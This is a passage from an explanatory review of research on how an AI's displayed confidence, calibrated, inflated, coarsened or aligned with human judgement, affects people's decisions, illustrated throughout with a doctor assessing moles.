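People working alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. The most accurate strategy was therefore to follow the AI every time, even when its confidence was 55%, so knowing its confidence could not help people choose better between its answer and their own. People seldom disagreed with the AI anyway when its confidence was high. The experiment spread its 72 participants over eight versions of the task, so it could have missed a small benefit.

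A low score therefore helps our doctor only if it leads her to do something better than guess unaided, such as order a biopsy or ask a colleague. The participants in this experiment had no such option.

### What people infer from a language model's wording

Users of a chat model usually see no confidence score and have to judge from the wording of an answer how likely it is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was correct. They compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities.

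The next table shows the results for ordinary explanations and for explanations worded to match the model's confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure").

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE of the model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE of people's estimates, ordinary wording | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE of people's estimates, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
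| AUROC of the model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC of people's estimates, ordinary wording | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC of people's estimates, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With ordinary wording, people were barely better than chance at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones. The models contained information that could help distinguish them, but the wording left most of it out. Wording matched to the models' confidence recovered a good part of that information.

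The matched results somewhat overstate the benefit of matching wording to confidence. Steyvers and colleagues showed people the three wordings regardless of the model's confidence, then kept only the responses where the wording matched that confidence. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best scores. For GPT-3.5, averaging over all the cut-offs they tried gives an ECE of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649, which is still better than ordinary wording.

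People also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of the answer and the model's confidence. But long explanations did not help them spot errors. The AUROC of people's estimates was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, which typically had nine words. One possible cause is that developers train chat models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer longer answers.

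On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and matched wording did not make these more accurate. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Matched wording helped them tell which answers to doubt, but like the participants predicting incomes, they did not have better answers of their own.

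*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 participants eight hard medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, and let them look things up. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words.

Shading words made people agree with the model more often. The other two displays lowered people's confidence in their own answers without changing how often they agreed. People who saw a score for each step also searched the web and opened the linked sources less often, which may mean they relied on the scores instead of checking for themselves. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

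Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the model's typical scores, which are often too high on wrong answers, so their study did not test calibrated confidence. It does show that a confidence display can replace the checking it is supposed to encourage. The models in both studies are also much weaker than those people use in late 2026. A calibrated model that is right on nearly every question will report confidence close to 100% almost every time, and its users will have to notice the rare exceptions.

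### People's own confidence drifts towards the AI's

An AI's confidence also affects how sure people are of themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people each make 120 income predictions in three stages of 40. They worked alone in the first stage, with an AI in the second and alone again in the third. The AI was right on 80% of its cases and reported an average confidence of 80.4%, so its average confidence nearly matched its accuracy.

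In the second stage, the gap between people's average confidence and the AI's shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations. In the third stage, without the AI, the gap was still about 0.3 standard deviations smaller than at the start. This happened whether the AI advised people, shared the decision with them or decided alone while they watched.

The drift mattered because people's accuracy stayed at about 64% throughout. Suppose someone is right 64% of the time and reports 70% confidence. If an AI's calibrated confidence of 80% raises hers to 75%, her overconfidence grows from 6 points to 11. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 participants were, like her, overconfident but less confident than the AI. Only 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence would have improved their calibration.

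A person's confidence also influences whether she takes advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence people had before seeing the AI's answer lowered their odds of adopting it by 42% when it conflicted with their own. Li and colleagues also found that when the AI acted as an adviser, participants with worse calibration more often rejected advice that would have corrected them, and their final decisions were less accurate. These correlations were modest and don't establish that worse calibration caused the errors.

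Participants drifted less when they learned after each prediction whether it was correct. By the third stage, the gap between them and the AI was no longer significantly different from the gap in the first stage. Our doctor would get such feedback only for the moles she sends for biopsy.

The study had no group that completed all three stages without an AI, and everyone saw the same average AI confidence. Some of the convergence could therefore have happened without the AI, as people with unusually high or low confidence in the first stage moved back towards the average.

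*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to different versions of one model that was right 94% of the time. Novices who practised with calibrated probabilities were as badly calibrated afterwards as before, with a calibration error (the reliability term of the Brier score) of about 0.06. Among those who practised with a more cautious version, the error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, although that version was itself worse calibrated (0.036 against 0.005).

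The two versions gave the same answers in the same order of confidence, so only the confidence numbers differed. In later tests without the AI, accuracy rose by about 3 to 4 percentage points in both groups, with no clear difference between them. However, the version calibrated to the facts left learners more overconfident than the cautious version did. The experiment measured what people learned, not how well they made decisions while they could see the scores.

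### What doctors get from a calibrated score

Most of these participants were online volunteers with little knowledge of the task. Doctors know more about their task, but there is less evidence about them. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found that, among radiologists with similar unaided accuracy, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from AI assistance. This is an association, so it doesn't show that improving a radiologist's calibration would increase the gain.

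Experts can still accept a model's errors when they see its confidence score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts who could see the model's uncertainty agreed with wrong classifications of blood cells in 12 of 30 responses. The study didn't measure how often they would have agreed without seeing the uncertainty.

Some medical models also report confidence that is almost useless to doctors. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), a model reported an average confidence of 9.8 out of 10 when it was right and 10 out of 10 every time it was wrong. With support from radiologists, its average confidence fell to 8.4 when it was right and 6.7 when it was wrong, so its confidence became informative only with their help.

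*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) found a similar problem in our doctor's field. Across 318 cases, three models rated their confidence in their first diagnosis at 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 on average, with little variation from case to case. They were about as confident on cases a panel of dermatologists found hard as on easy ones. A clinic that referred patients to a dermatologist whenever the model's confidence was low would miss many difficult cases. Recalibration would not fix this, because our doctor would still see almost the same number for every mole.

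Even if a model's scores separate high-risk from low-risk patients, calibration would still spare a doctor from having to learn what each score means. Li and Steyvers told their participants the right answer after every trial, so people could learn what a score of 70 was worth even if it was wrong as a probability. A doctor gets less feedback, but if a score of 0.2 means a 20% risk, she can compare it with her threshold on the first day. She may still give that 20% too little weight, and a developer who overstated the confidence to make up for this would make the model miscalibrated.

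## Do people decide better when the AI's confidence comes from other people's judgements?

To test whether an AI should overstate its confidence, Vodrahalli and colleagues averaged the answers of earlier participants who had worked without advice, and showed the average to new participants as an AI's answer. People answered by moving a pointer along a scale between two options, with the midpoint meaning "unsure", so the average gave both an answer and a confidence level. For example, if three people put the chance that a painting is Baroque at 90%, 80% and 40%, the advice would be "Baroque, 70%".

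An average like this differs from the human label distribution, which would be unanimous if everyone were 60% sure of the same answer.

### Advice that people should have copied

The experiment had four tasks with 32 questions each. Participants chose which of two periods a painting came from, chose which of two US cities matched a photograph, judged whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or guessed a person's income level from census data. They first answered alone by placing a pointer on a scale, then saw the advice marked on the same scale and could move their pointer. Across the four tasks, the advice had an ECE of 0.074 against the correct answers.

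| Task | People alone | Advice | People after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% | 75.5% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 77.1% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| Income | 70.1% | 78.1% | 73.6% |

In every task, people would have done better on average by copying the advice, but they moved their pointer on only 35% to 56% of questions, depending on the task. Almost anything that made them follow the advice more often could therefore raise their accuracy.

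Vodrahalli and colleagues used these responses to train a two-stage model of how people respond to advice. One small neural network predicts whether a person will move the pointer, and another predicts how far she will move it if she does. Both use her first answer, the advice, and facts about her such as her age, education and opinion of AI.

They then looked for the way of displaying confidence that would give the best final answers according to this model. If *p* is the original confidence in the advised answer, the displayed confidence *p*′ satisfies

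$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \alpha \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

The advised answer never changes. A larger α stretches the differences between confident and unconfident advice, while β adds a fixed boost to all of it. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, the displayed confidence never falls below 73%. The best fit had a large β, so even advice close to 50:50 looked fairly confident. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that advice helps people little until it is confident enough to make them reconsider.

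In a test of this, 50 new US participants per task were randomly given either the original or the overstated advice. The overstated advice improved accuracy more in nearly all the tasks. In a UK repeat of two of the tasks, again with 50 people each, it improved accuracy by 8.5 percentage points more than the original advice for paintings and 1.7 points more for cities. With the two countries pooled, the difference in accuracy was statistically significant (*p* = 0.009).

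Participants also became more confident in correct answers, but this is weaker evidence. The measure counts confidence as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. Someone who is right 75% of the time and always puts her pointer halfway to one end scores 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.25. If she always moves it all the way to the end, she scores 0.50 with the same number of right answers. According to the paper's appendix, participants' bonuses used the same measure and depended on the answers they gave before seeing the advice, so they may have had no financial reason to use the advice.

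### Was the average too cautious?

Overstating the advice may have misled people, but it may also have corrected an average that was too cautious. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why averages of people's probabilities tend to be too close to 50%.

One reason is that when most answers are near one end of the scale, a mistaken answer can be far off in only one direction. If nine people say 95% and a tenth misreads the question and says 5%, the average drops to 86%. No tenth answer could have raised it above 95.5%. The median avoids this problem because it stays at 95%.

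The other reason affects the median too. A sensible forecaster who knows she is missing information will give a less extreme probability, but the group as a whole may have much of what each member lacks. Suppose an event has a 50% chance before anyone looks into it, and five people each find a different, independent clue that on its own justifies 60%. Each clue multiplies the odds by 1.5, so all five multiply the odds by 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, which gives a probability of 88%. The average and median of their forecasts are still 60%, which would be right only if all five had found the same clue.

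Baron and colleagues correct the average *p* with the formula

$$t(p) = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

which multiplies the log odds by *a*. Values of *a* above 1 push the forecast towards 0 or 1, which forecasters call extremising. This is exactly the display that Vodrahalli and colleagues used, with *a* = α and no fixed boost. The next table compares extremising with a boost alone.

| Average confidence | Extremised (*a* = 2.5) | Fixed boost only (α = 1, β = 1) |
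|---|---|---|
| 51% | 53% | 74% |
| 60% | 73% | 80% |
| 80% | 97% | 92% |

Extremising barely changes an average of 51%, because a nearly balanced crowd gives little reason to favour either answer. The fixed boost raises the same 51% to 74%. The fitted display relied on a large boost, which an overcautious average can't fully justify.

But the advice on paintings was probably too cautious. On a scale that counts confidence in a wrong answer as negative, the average advice was similar in all four tasks, although its accuracy ranged from 78% to 90%. The pooled ECE could hide this. If the advice were 84% confident on both paintings and sarcasm, its confidence would be about 6 points too low on paintings and 6 points too high on sarcasm, but it would look almost perfectly calibrated with the two tasks pooled. Participants also heard that the advice was about 80% accurate, which was too low for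 paintings.

A small follow-up experiment suggests that the AI's confidence did not need to be exaggerated or to vary between paintings. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave about 100 people the painting task with one of four displays, two of which showed the same confidence for every painting.

| Confidence displayed | People | Accuracy before and after advice | Gain, adjusted for first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
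| Original average | 25 | 69.0% → 79.2% | 19.0 points |
| Overstated average | 28 | 69.9% → 82.7% | 28.5 points |
| Always 75% | 23 | 63.2% → 79.8% | 26.5 points |
| Always 97.5% | 24 | 70.3% → 81.5% | 29.1 points |

(The adjusted gains are larger than the raw ones because they give equal weight to each level of first answer, including confident mistakes.)

The third display understated the accuracy of advice that was right about 90% of the time, yet people seem to have gained more from it than from the original average. The groups were so small that the ranking is unreliable, but the results fit the simple explanation that people gained by following advice much better than their own judgement. The experiment would have needed another group that saw the average recalibrated to the facts to separate this explanation from the effect of correcting a cautious average.

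Extremising can also make forecasts worse. Baron and colleagues report cases where the best *a* was below 1, presumably because people's forecasts were already too extreme. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* confirms that averages of well-calibrated forecasts are underconfident, but its method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the dataset. It did so more often when some forecasts were above the base rate and others below it.

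It also argues that forecasters should push an average away from the base rate instead of away from 50%. Suppose 5% of the moles in a clinic are malignant, and several doctors put the chance for one of them at 20% on average. Extremising away from 50% with *a* = 2.5 would lower this to 3%, so the mole would look safer than a typical one even though the doctors judged it riskier.

A correction that moves a score closer to the facts may move it further from people's labels. If doctors split 70:30 and a developer applies the same *a* to that split, the model's output becomes 89:11 and its DistCE rises from 0 to 0.19.

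### Simpler advice without deception

Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their display can mislead users, and they do not recommend it for practical use. Their participants only had to pick the likelier answer. Our doctor also has to weigh the harm of a missed cancer against that of an unnecessary biopsy, so an inflated score could be dangerous. Suppose a calibrated model is 85% confident that a mole is benign, and she orders a biopsy whenever the risk of cancer is above 10%. The risk here is 15%, so she should order one. With a boost of β = 1, the model would display 94%, which implies a risk of only 6%, and she would not order the biopsy.

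A developer could instead adjust the displayed confidence to how serious each kind of error would be for the user, as Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest for high-risk settings. The number still wouldn't mean what it appears to mean. Users might also discount the scores once they noticed that they were inflated, and the experiments didn't follow people for long enough to find out.

An alternative is to give people less detailed but still accurate information about the AI's confidence. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) replaced an AI's probability with a statement of whether it was above or below a cut-off. They tested this with 149 loan specialists, with an average of 12 years of experience, who decided whether to approve real loan applications. The specialists earned ten cents each time they approved a loan that had been repaid on time or denied one that had not. The AI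 had learned from repayment records, so its scores were not based on human judgements.

Each specialist made ten decisions under each of five conditions, in random order.

| What the specialist saw with the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.8% |
| The AI's probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 50% | 73.8% |
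| Whether the probability was above 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% cut-off beat the full probability by 4 points, or by 3 points after adjusting for differences between the applications. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with the 50% cut-off. The other two cut-offs did no better than the full probability, so the benefit didn't come from simplicity alone.

Removing information can help people decide better. Suppose a specialist averages her own estimate of an applicant's chance of repaying with the AI's, and approves the loan if the average is above 50%. If her estimate is 30% and the AI's is 60%, the average is 45% and she denies the loan. If she learns only that the AI's estimate is above 50%, and that 80% of such applicants repay, she averages 30% with 80%, gets 55% and approves it. Approving was the better choice because the AI in this experiment had all the information that she had.

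The same message can also hurt. If her own estimate is 10% and she sees the AI's estimate of 95%, her average would be 52.5% and she would approve. With only the message, her average would be 45% and she would deny. Whether people gain overall depends on how often the message helps and how often it hurts, and it seems to have helped the specialists more often.

They would have done even better by following the AI every time, which would have made 82% of their decisions correct. This limits what we can learn from the experiment about our doctor, who has information about the mole that an AI working from a photograph lacks. If her examination is reassuring, she might reasonably overrule a 52% chance of melanoma but not a 95% chance, and a message of "above 50%" would hide the difference.

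The cut-off also has to suit the decision. The specialists all had the same payoffs, so Dreyfuss and Hoong could use a 50% cut-off for everyone. A clinic whose doctors have thresholds of 10% and 25% would need a different message for each. Many people also dislike getting less information. At the end of the experiment, 69 of the 149 specialists chose the full probability, 45 chose a yes-or-no message and 35 chose to work without AI.

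### Learning from a cautious crowd

Vodrahalli and colleagues made a crowd's confidence more extreme so that people would follow it. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, by Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, reports a benefit from leaving such confidence cautious. To train the network in that experiment, skilled annotators gave the probability that each white blood cell was a "blast", an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. The network's developers corrected each annotator's over- or underconfidence, averaged the results for each image, corrected the averages and trained the network to predict the corrected averages.

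The resulting confidence was too low for a network that was right about 94% of the time. Hegeman and colleagues therefore made a second version with recalibrated probabilities and a third that gave only the label. They randomly assigned 100 novices to each version.

Participants first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw the network's answer after giving each of their own. Finally, they judged 180 cells without feedback or AI. The table compares the first and last stages. Calibration error is again the reliability term of the Brier score.

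| Version of the network | Calibration error at first | Calibration error at the end | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious | 0.063 | 0.041 | 3.8 points |
| Recalibrated | 0.062 | About the same | 3.0 points |
| Labels only | 0.067 | About the same | 2.6 points |

Only the cautious version's advantage in calibration was statistically clear.

The novices who later saw the cautious network started with an average Brier score of about 0.255, estimated from their calibration error and resolution. That is slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. By the end, their score had improved to about 0.22. According to the curve that Hegeman and colleagues fitted, an answer of 90% corresponded to an actual frequency of roughly 68% in the first stage and about 77% in the last.

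People seem to have learned to be less sure in general, but not which cells to be less sure about. To check this, Hegeman and colleagues statistically corrected for each person's overall overconfidence and measured how informative the remaining differences between that person's answers were. On this measure, the two groups that had seen probabilities improved no more than the group that had seen only labels. A trainee who learned from such a display might say 75% instead of 90% about a typical mole, but she would be no better at spotting the difficult ones.

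The benefit probably depends little on whether the network's confidence comes from people's judgements. The recalibrated version is the original with its log odds multiplied by a constant, as in extremising. A developer could therefore shrink the log odds of a network trained on pathologists' diagnoses and get similarly cautious scores. Hegeman and colleagues attribute the improvement to the match between the display and the learners, who were overconfident and needed to see less confident judgements. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that people's confidence moves towards that of an AI they work with.

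Participants saw the network's answers only after giving their own, so the experiment did not test assisted decisions. If they could consult the network before deciding, novices who are right about 70% of the time should nearly always follow a network that is right 94% of the time, and cautious scores might make them less willing to do so. The display that best helps people learn could therefore be a poor aid to decisions. Hegeman and colleagues recommend keeping the calibrated probability available and disclosing any version altered for teaching. They tested people in only one session, so the improvement may not last.

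### Warning people that experts disagree

A system can warn our doctor that her colleagues would probably disagree about a mole, instead of turning other people's judgements into a score. She can't tell from the warning who is right, but it could help her decide when to ask for a second opinion.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, trained models to find photographs of the retina on which doctors were likely to disagree. Doctors had graded each photograph for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. On more than 20% of the photographs graded by several doctors, they disagreed about whether the patient needed to see a specialist.

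One approach is to predict the human label distribution and calculate from it how likely two doctors are to disagree:

$$1 - \sum_c p_c^2$$

where *p*₍c₎ is the predicted share of doctors who give grade *c*. Raghu and colleagues prove that this overestimates disagreement when doctors know things that the model doesn't. Suppose two groups of patients have identical-looking moles, but one group has a family history of melanoma. All the doctors say "malignant" for that group and "benign" for the other, so they never disagree. A model that sees only the photographs would correctly learn that half of all labels are "malignant". The formula would then give 1 − 0.25 − 0.25, a 50% chance that two doctors disagree.

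Raghu and colleagues instead trained a model directly on whether doctors had disagreed about each photograph. In the mole example, such a model would learn that doctors never disagree. On retinal photographs, it predicted disagreement slightly better than the best model that first predicted the label distribution, with an AUROC of 0.781 against 0.766.

They also tested the models on photographs that specialists had discussed until they reached a consensus. The best direct model ranked these by how far individual grades were from the consensus, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the true ranking. A ranking based on the grades of five doctors did equally well. A hospital could use such a model to choose which patients get a second opinion, but the study did not test whether warnings from the model improved doctors' diagnoses.

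*CheXthought* (2026) extends the idea to chest X-rays and also predicts when an AI will disagree with doctors. Its model predicted an average disagreement of 35.1%, close to the observed 32.3%. Matching the average doesn't show that the model can identify the X-rays on which AI and doctors disagree, since a model that predicted 35% for every X-ray would match just as well.

The X-ray results also show a problem with using disagreement between AI models in place of disagreement between doctors, although this approach looked promising for texts.

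| Finding | Doctors disagree with each other | AI models disagree with doctors | AI models disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 31.8% | 32.3% | 33.8% |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 30.8% | 38.4% | 52.9% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 37.6% | 34.0% | 20.9% |
| Nothing abnormal | 26.4% | 44.1% | 24.4% |

The overall disagreement rates are almost the same, but the models often agreed with each other about pneumothorax, where doctors disagreed most. A clinic that asked for a second opinion only when AI models disagreed could miss many of those cases. Part of the difference may come from the images, because *CheXthought* used different sets of X-rays to measure disagreement among doctors and among AI models.

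Two studies from 2020 went further by showing experts' disagreements to medical professionals. Schaekermann (2020), in *Ambiguity-aware AI Assistants for Medical Data Analysis*, compared two assistants that suggested labels for medical recordings and reported their uncertainty. One also highlighted cases likely to divide experts and gave arguments for the competing labels. Experts who used it reviewed a larger proportion of the contentious cases. How accurately they revised the assistant's labels depended on whether the arguments were relevant to the case.

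That assistant was a simulation based on real discussions between experts, so a model that had to predict disagreement would presumably do worse. The assistant also presented the highlighting and the arguments together, so it is hard to say how much the highlighting alone contributed. Reviewing a larger number of contentious cases is useful if the extra reviews catch mistakes, but it takes experts' time away from other cases, some of which may contain mistakes that nobody disputes.

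Knowing why experts disagree may help more than knowing how much they disagree. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Huang, 2020) describes an experiment with ten eye-care professionals who were not specialists. They received feedback on their errors in difficult cases, either with or without the discussions in which experts had settled those cases. Schaekermann's thesis, *Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity* (2020), describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that reading the discussions significantly improved diagnostic accuracy. Ten people is a small sample, but the result is plausible. If our doctor learns only that three colleagues in ten would call a mole malignant, she has to guess why, whereas knowing that they noticed an irregular border lets her check it herself.

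*Doubting AI Predictions* proposes identifying cases where some experts would probably disagree with an algorithm, then recommending one of those experts for a second opinion. This requires predictions about individual experts, because a label distribution doesn't show who holds the minority view.

None of these studies varied how closely a model's confidence matched the human label distribution and then measured people's assisted decisions. To do that, researchers could take two models that give the same answers but differ in DistCE, randomly assign each doctor to one, and compare the doctors' decisions with biopsy results. A third group should see the same answers with confidence calibrated to biopsy results. Otherwise, if doctors did better with the lower-DistCE model, it might just be because its confidence happened to be closer to the actual risk of cancer.

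## Do people decide better when the AI's confidence is aligned with their own?

The theorems about human alignment describe limits on what our doctor could achieve with an AI, but not how well she would actually do. Some evidence on that comes from records of people doing four guessing tasks and from a card game designed to vary alignment.

### Four tasks with different alignment

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* tested its theory on an existing dataset of 15,063 predictions by 471 people in the US. The tasks were the four from the previous section: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes. People again answered before and after seeing the advice.

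For each task, the table gives the alignment error and the AUROC of the AI's confidence, people's first answers and their revised answers. The painting and city tasks have no natural "yes", so one of the two options was picked at random to count as "yes".

| Task | Maximum alignment error | ECE | AUROC: AI alone | AUROC: people alone | AUROC: people with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.013 | 0.066 | 0.844 | 0.790 | 0.847 |
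| Paintings | 0.058 | 0.084 | 0.867 | 0.727 | 0.820 |
| Sarcasm | 0.224 | 0.085 | 0.899 | 0.825 | 0.865 |
| Income | 0.298 | 0.109 | 0.800 | 0.773 | 0.799 |

People with the AI beat the AI alone only on cities, the best-aligned task, and the paper counts this as support for the theory. The results for the other tasks fit the theory less well. Alignment was worst for incomes, yet people with the AI fell short of the AI alone by only 0.001. The largest shortfall, 0.047, was for paintings, the second-best-aligned task. The lead on cities was only 0.003, which could easily be chance with about 32 photographs.

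Misalignment can't explain why people do worse than the AI alone. Always following the AI is a monotone policy, so a monotone decision maker can match the AI however badly aligned its confidence is with her own. Misalignment only limits how much better than the AI she can do. If she does worse, the obvious explanation is that she gave its advice too little weight.

The experiment that produced the data supports this explanation. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021) gave people the same advice, randomly labeled as coming from an AI or a human. On paintings, accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points with the "AI" label and by 7.1 points with the "human" label. Since the advice was the same, nearly five points of the improvement depended on something other than alignment. Across the tasks, people changed their answers on only 34% to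 54.5% of questions.

(The same paper had dermatologists decide whether to biopsy a lesion, which is exactly our doctor's problem. But that experiment also compared human with AI advice, so it can't show whether alignment matters.)

Comparing four tasks would be weak evidence even if better alignment had consistently gone with better decisions. The tasks differ in difficulty and in how much people know about them, and the better-aligned tasks also had lower ECEs, so we couldn't tell whether alignment or calibration had helped. The paper states that it does not show a benefit from better alignment on any one task and that its conclusions should be treated with caution.

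The alignment errors are also uncertain. The thousands of predictions for each task concern only about 32 questions, so a few odd questions can create or hide a violation. For paintings and cities, picking the "yes" options again would also change the result. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues later divided the same predictions into finer levels of confidence, the maximum alignment error rose from 0.013 to 0.065 for cities and fell from 0.224 to 0.130 for sarcasm. The order of the four tasks stayed the same.

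The data support the assumption that people behave monotonically. Whatever their first answer, participants on average moved further towards "yes" when the AI's confidence in "yes" was higher. They seem to have expected higher confidence to mean that "yes" was more likely to be correct, even on the tasks where it sometimes meant that "yes" was less likely.

### A crowd that shares its members' mistakes

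The "AI" in these tasks was again an average of about 50 answers from earlier participants, but this time Vodrahalli and colleagues added noise. For each new participant, they moved a quarter of the averages towards the right answer by a fifth of the scale, moved another quarter away from it by the same amount, and left the rest alone. Because the two shifts were equally likely, they carried no information about the right answer. But they made the advice less accurate. On paintings, it was right about 77% of the time, compared with 90% for the unaltered average in the later experiments.

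The AI confidence that produced alignment errors above 0.2 for sarcasm and incomes was therefore based on other people's judgements. Confidence that reflects what people think can still be poorly aligned with the confidence of the individuals who use the AI.

Shared mistakes are a likely cause. On incomes, people's accuracy before advice averaged 70.4%, with a standard deviation of 28.8 points across the 32 cases. If at least half of the participants had been right about every case, the standard deviation could not have exceeded 25 points. So there must have been cases that most people got wrong, and the average judgment of 50 similar people would usually favor the same wrong answer. An individual and the crowd can then both be confident of a high income when the true income is low. With enough of these cases, the chance of a high income falls as both confidences rise.

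Accuracy varied less between questions in the other tasks, with standard deviations of 20.3 points for sarcasm and about 17 for paintings and cities. Their alignment errors follow roughly the same order, but four tasks are too few to prove a connection.

Our doctor could run into the same problem. Suppose dermatologists tend to mistake one kind of harmless mole for melanoma, and a model matches their label distribution exactly, so its DistCE is 0. The model would report a high share of "malignant" for these moles. Our doctor, who had the same training, would be alarmed too, and the model's agreement would reassure her that she was right. A model trained on biopsy results might learn that such moles are usually harmless, if they look different from melanomas in a photograph.

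Any conclusion about DistCE from these data is an inference. The participants saw averaged confidence instead of the share of people who chose each label, and the added noise changed which questions got the same score. A model with a low DistCE could be better or worse aligned than this crowd.

### A card game with rigged samples

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez designed a card game to vary alignment within a single task. In each round, the computer draws one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The player sees 21 cards from the pile, states how confident she is that the drawn card is red, and guesses its colour. She then sees the AI's confidence that the card is red and can change her guess. She wins a point if her final guess is correct, loses one if it is wrong, and is paid £0.12 per point at the end. The computer reveals the card after each of the 24 rounds.

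The AI's confidence is calibrated by design. It reports each number for two piles, one with more red cards than the number implies and one with fewer, by the same amount. For example, it might report 69% for both a pile with 50 red cards (77%) and a pile with 40 (62%). That is too low for the first pile and too high for the second, but the two piles average 69%.

The researchers controlled alignment by varying how the game chose the 21 cards that players saw. One group saw a fair sample. For the other groups, the game gave each card of one colour four times the weight of a card of the other colour. The next table shows roughly the average share of visible cards that would be red for the two example piles.

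| Cards shown | Pile that is 77% red | Pile that is 62% red |
|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | 77% | 62% |
| Biased away from the AI's confidence | 92% | 35% |
| Biased towards the AI's confidence | 54% | 84% |

In the last row, the bias is so strong that it overshoots the AI's 69%, and the pile with fewer red cards looks redder. The AI reports the same number for both piles, so the chance of red falls as the player's own confidence in red rises. This violates alignment, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated.

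A fourth group saw the same misleading cards as in the last row, but the researchers had realigned the AI's confidence. They recruited 703 people, 302 of whom only supplied data for this realignment. After dropping players whose answers in simple test rounds were far from everyone else's, they had 340 players in the four groups.

| Group | Players | Maximum alignment error | Measured ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
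| Cards biased towards the AI's confidence | 85 | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| The same kind of cards, realigned AI | 91 | 0.12 | 0.033 |
| Cards biased away from the AI's confidence | 85 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Fair sample | 79 | 0.06 | 0.055 |

The two best-aligned AIs had the highest ECE, so ranking the AIs by ECE would have put them last, behind even the worst-aligned one. These differences in ECE probably come mostly from which cards the computer happened to draw, because the original AI was calibrated by design.

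### Better alignment with different cards

Because winning a round depends partly on luck, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez compared each guess with the best possible one, the colour of most cards in the pile. They analysed rounds in which the player's first guess was that colour separately from those in which it was not.

When players began with the worse colour, the two best-aligned groups switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often than the worst-aligned group. The odds in favour of a real difference were over 100 to 1 for both groups. When players began with the better colour, the two groups kept it less often than the worst-aligned group, by an estimated 1 and 2 points.

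The 15-point difference applies only to rounds that began badly. If a quarter of rounds began that way and the difference in the rest was −1 or −2 points, the overall gain would be 2 to 3 points.

It is also hard to credit alignment alone for the difference, because the groups saw different cards, and players with fair samples had better evidence. Someone who made the best use of the visible cards would have been right 73.9% of the time with fair samples, but only 68.6% of the time in the worst-aligned group. Looking only at rounds that began badly accounts for some groups having more of them, but the kind of round still differed between groups.

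If a pile has 40 red cards out of 65 but a player sees a sample that is only 35% red, she will probably guess black, which is wrong. In the group with cards biased away from the AI's confidence, players see such a sample when the AI overstates the share of red cards, for example by reporting 69%, while in the group with cards biased towards it, they see one when the AI understates the share, for example by reporting 54%. With the same pile and visible cards, a player who hears 69% has much more reason to switch to red than one who hears 54%.

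Alignment may help in general partly by producing strong advice where people are wrong. In this game, though, the advice was strong there because of how the researchers matched samples to piles. A real AI could be well aligned without giving its strongest advice where its users are mistaken.

The limit that misalignment puts on monotone players' accuracy doesn't explain the 15 points either. In an appendix to the preprint, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated the accuracy of the best monotone policy for each group and found that it barely differed between groups. The accuracy of players' final guesses differed more, so players in the worst-aligned group must have fallen further short of the best accuracy they could have reached.

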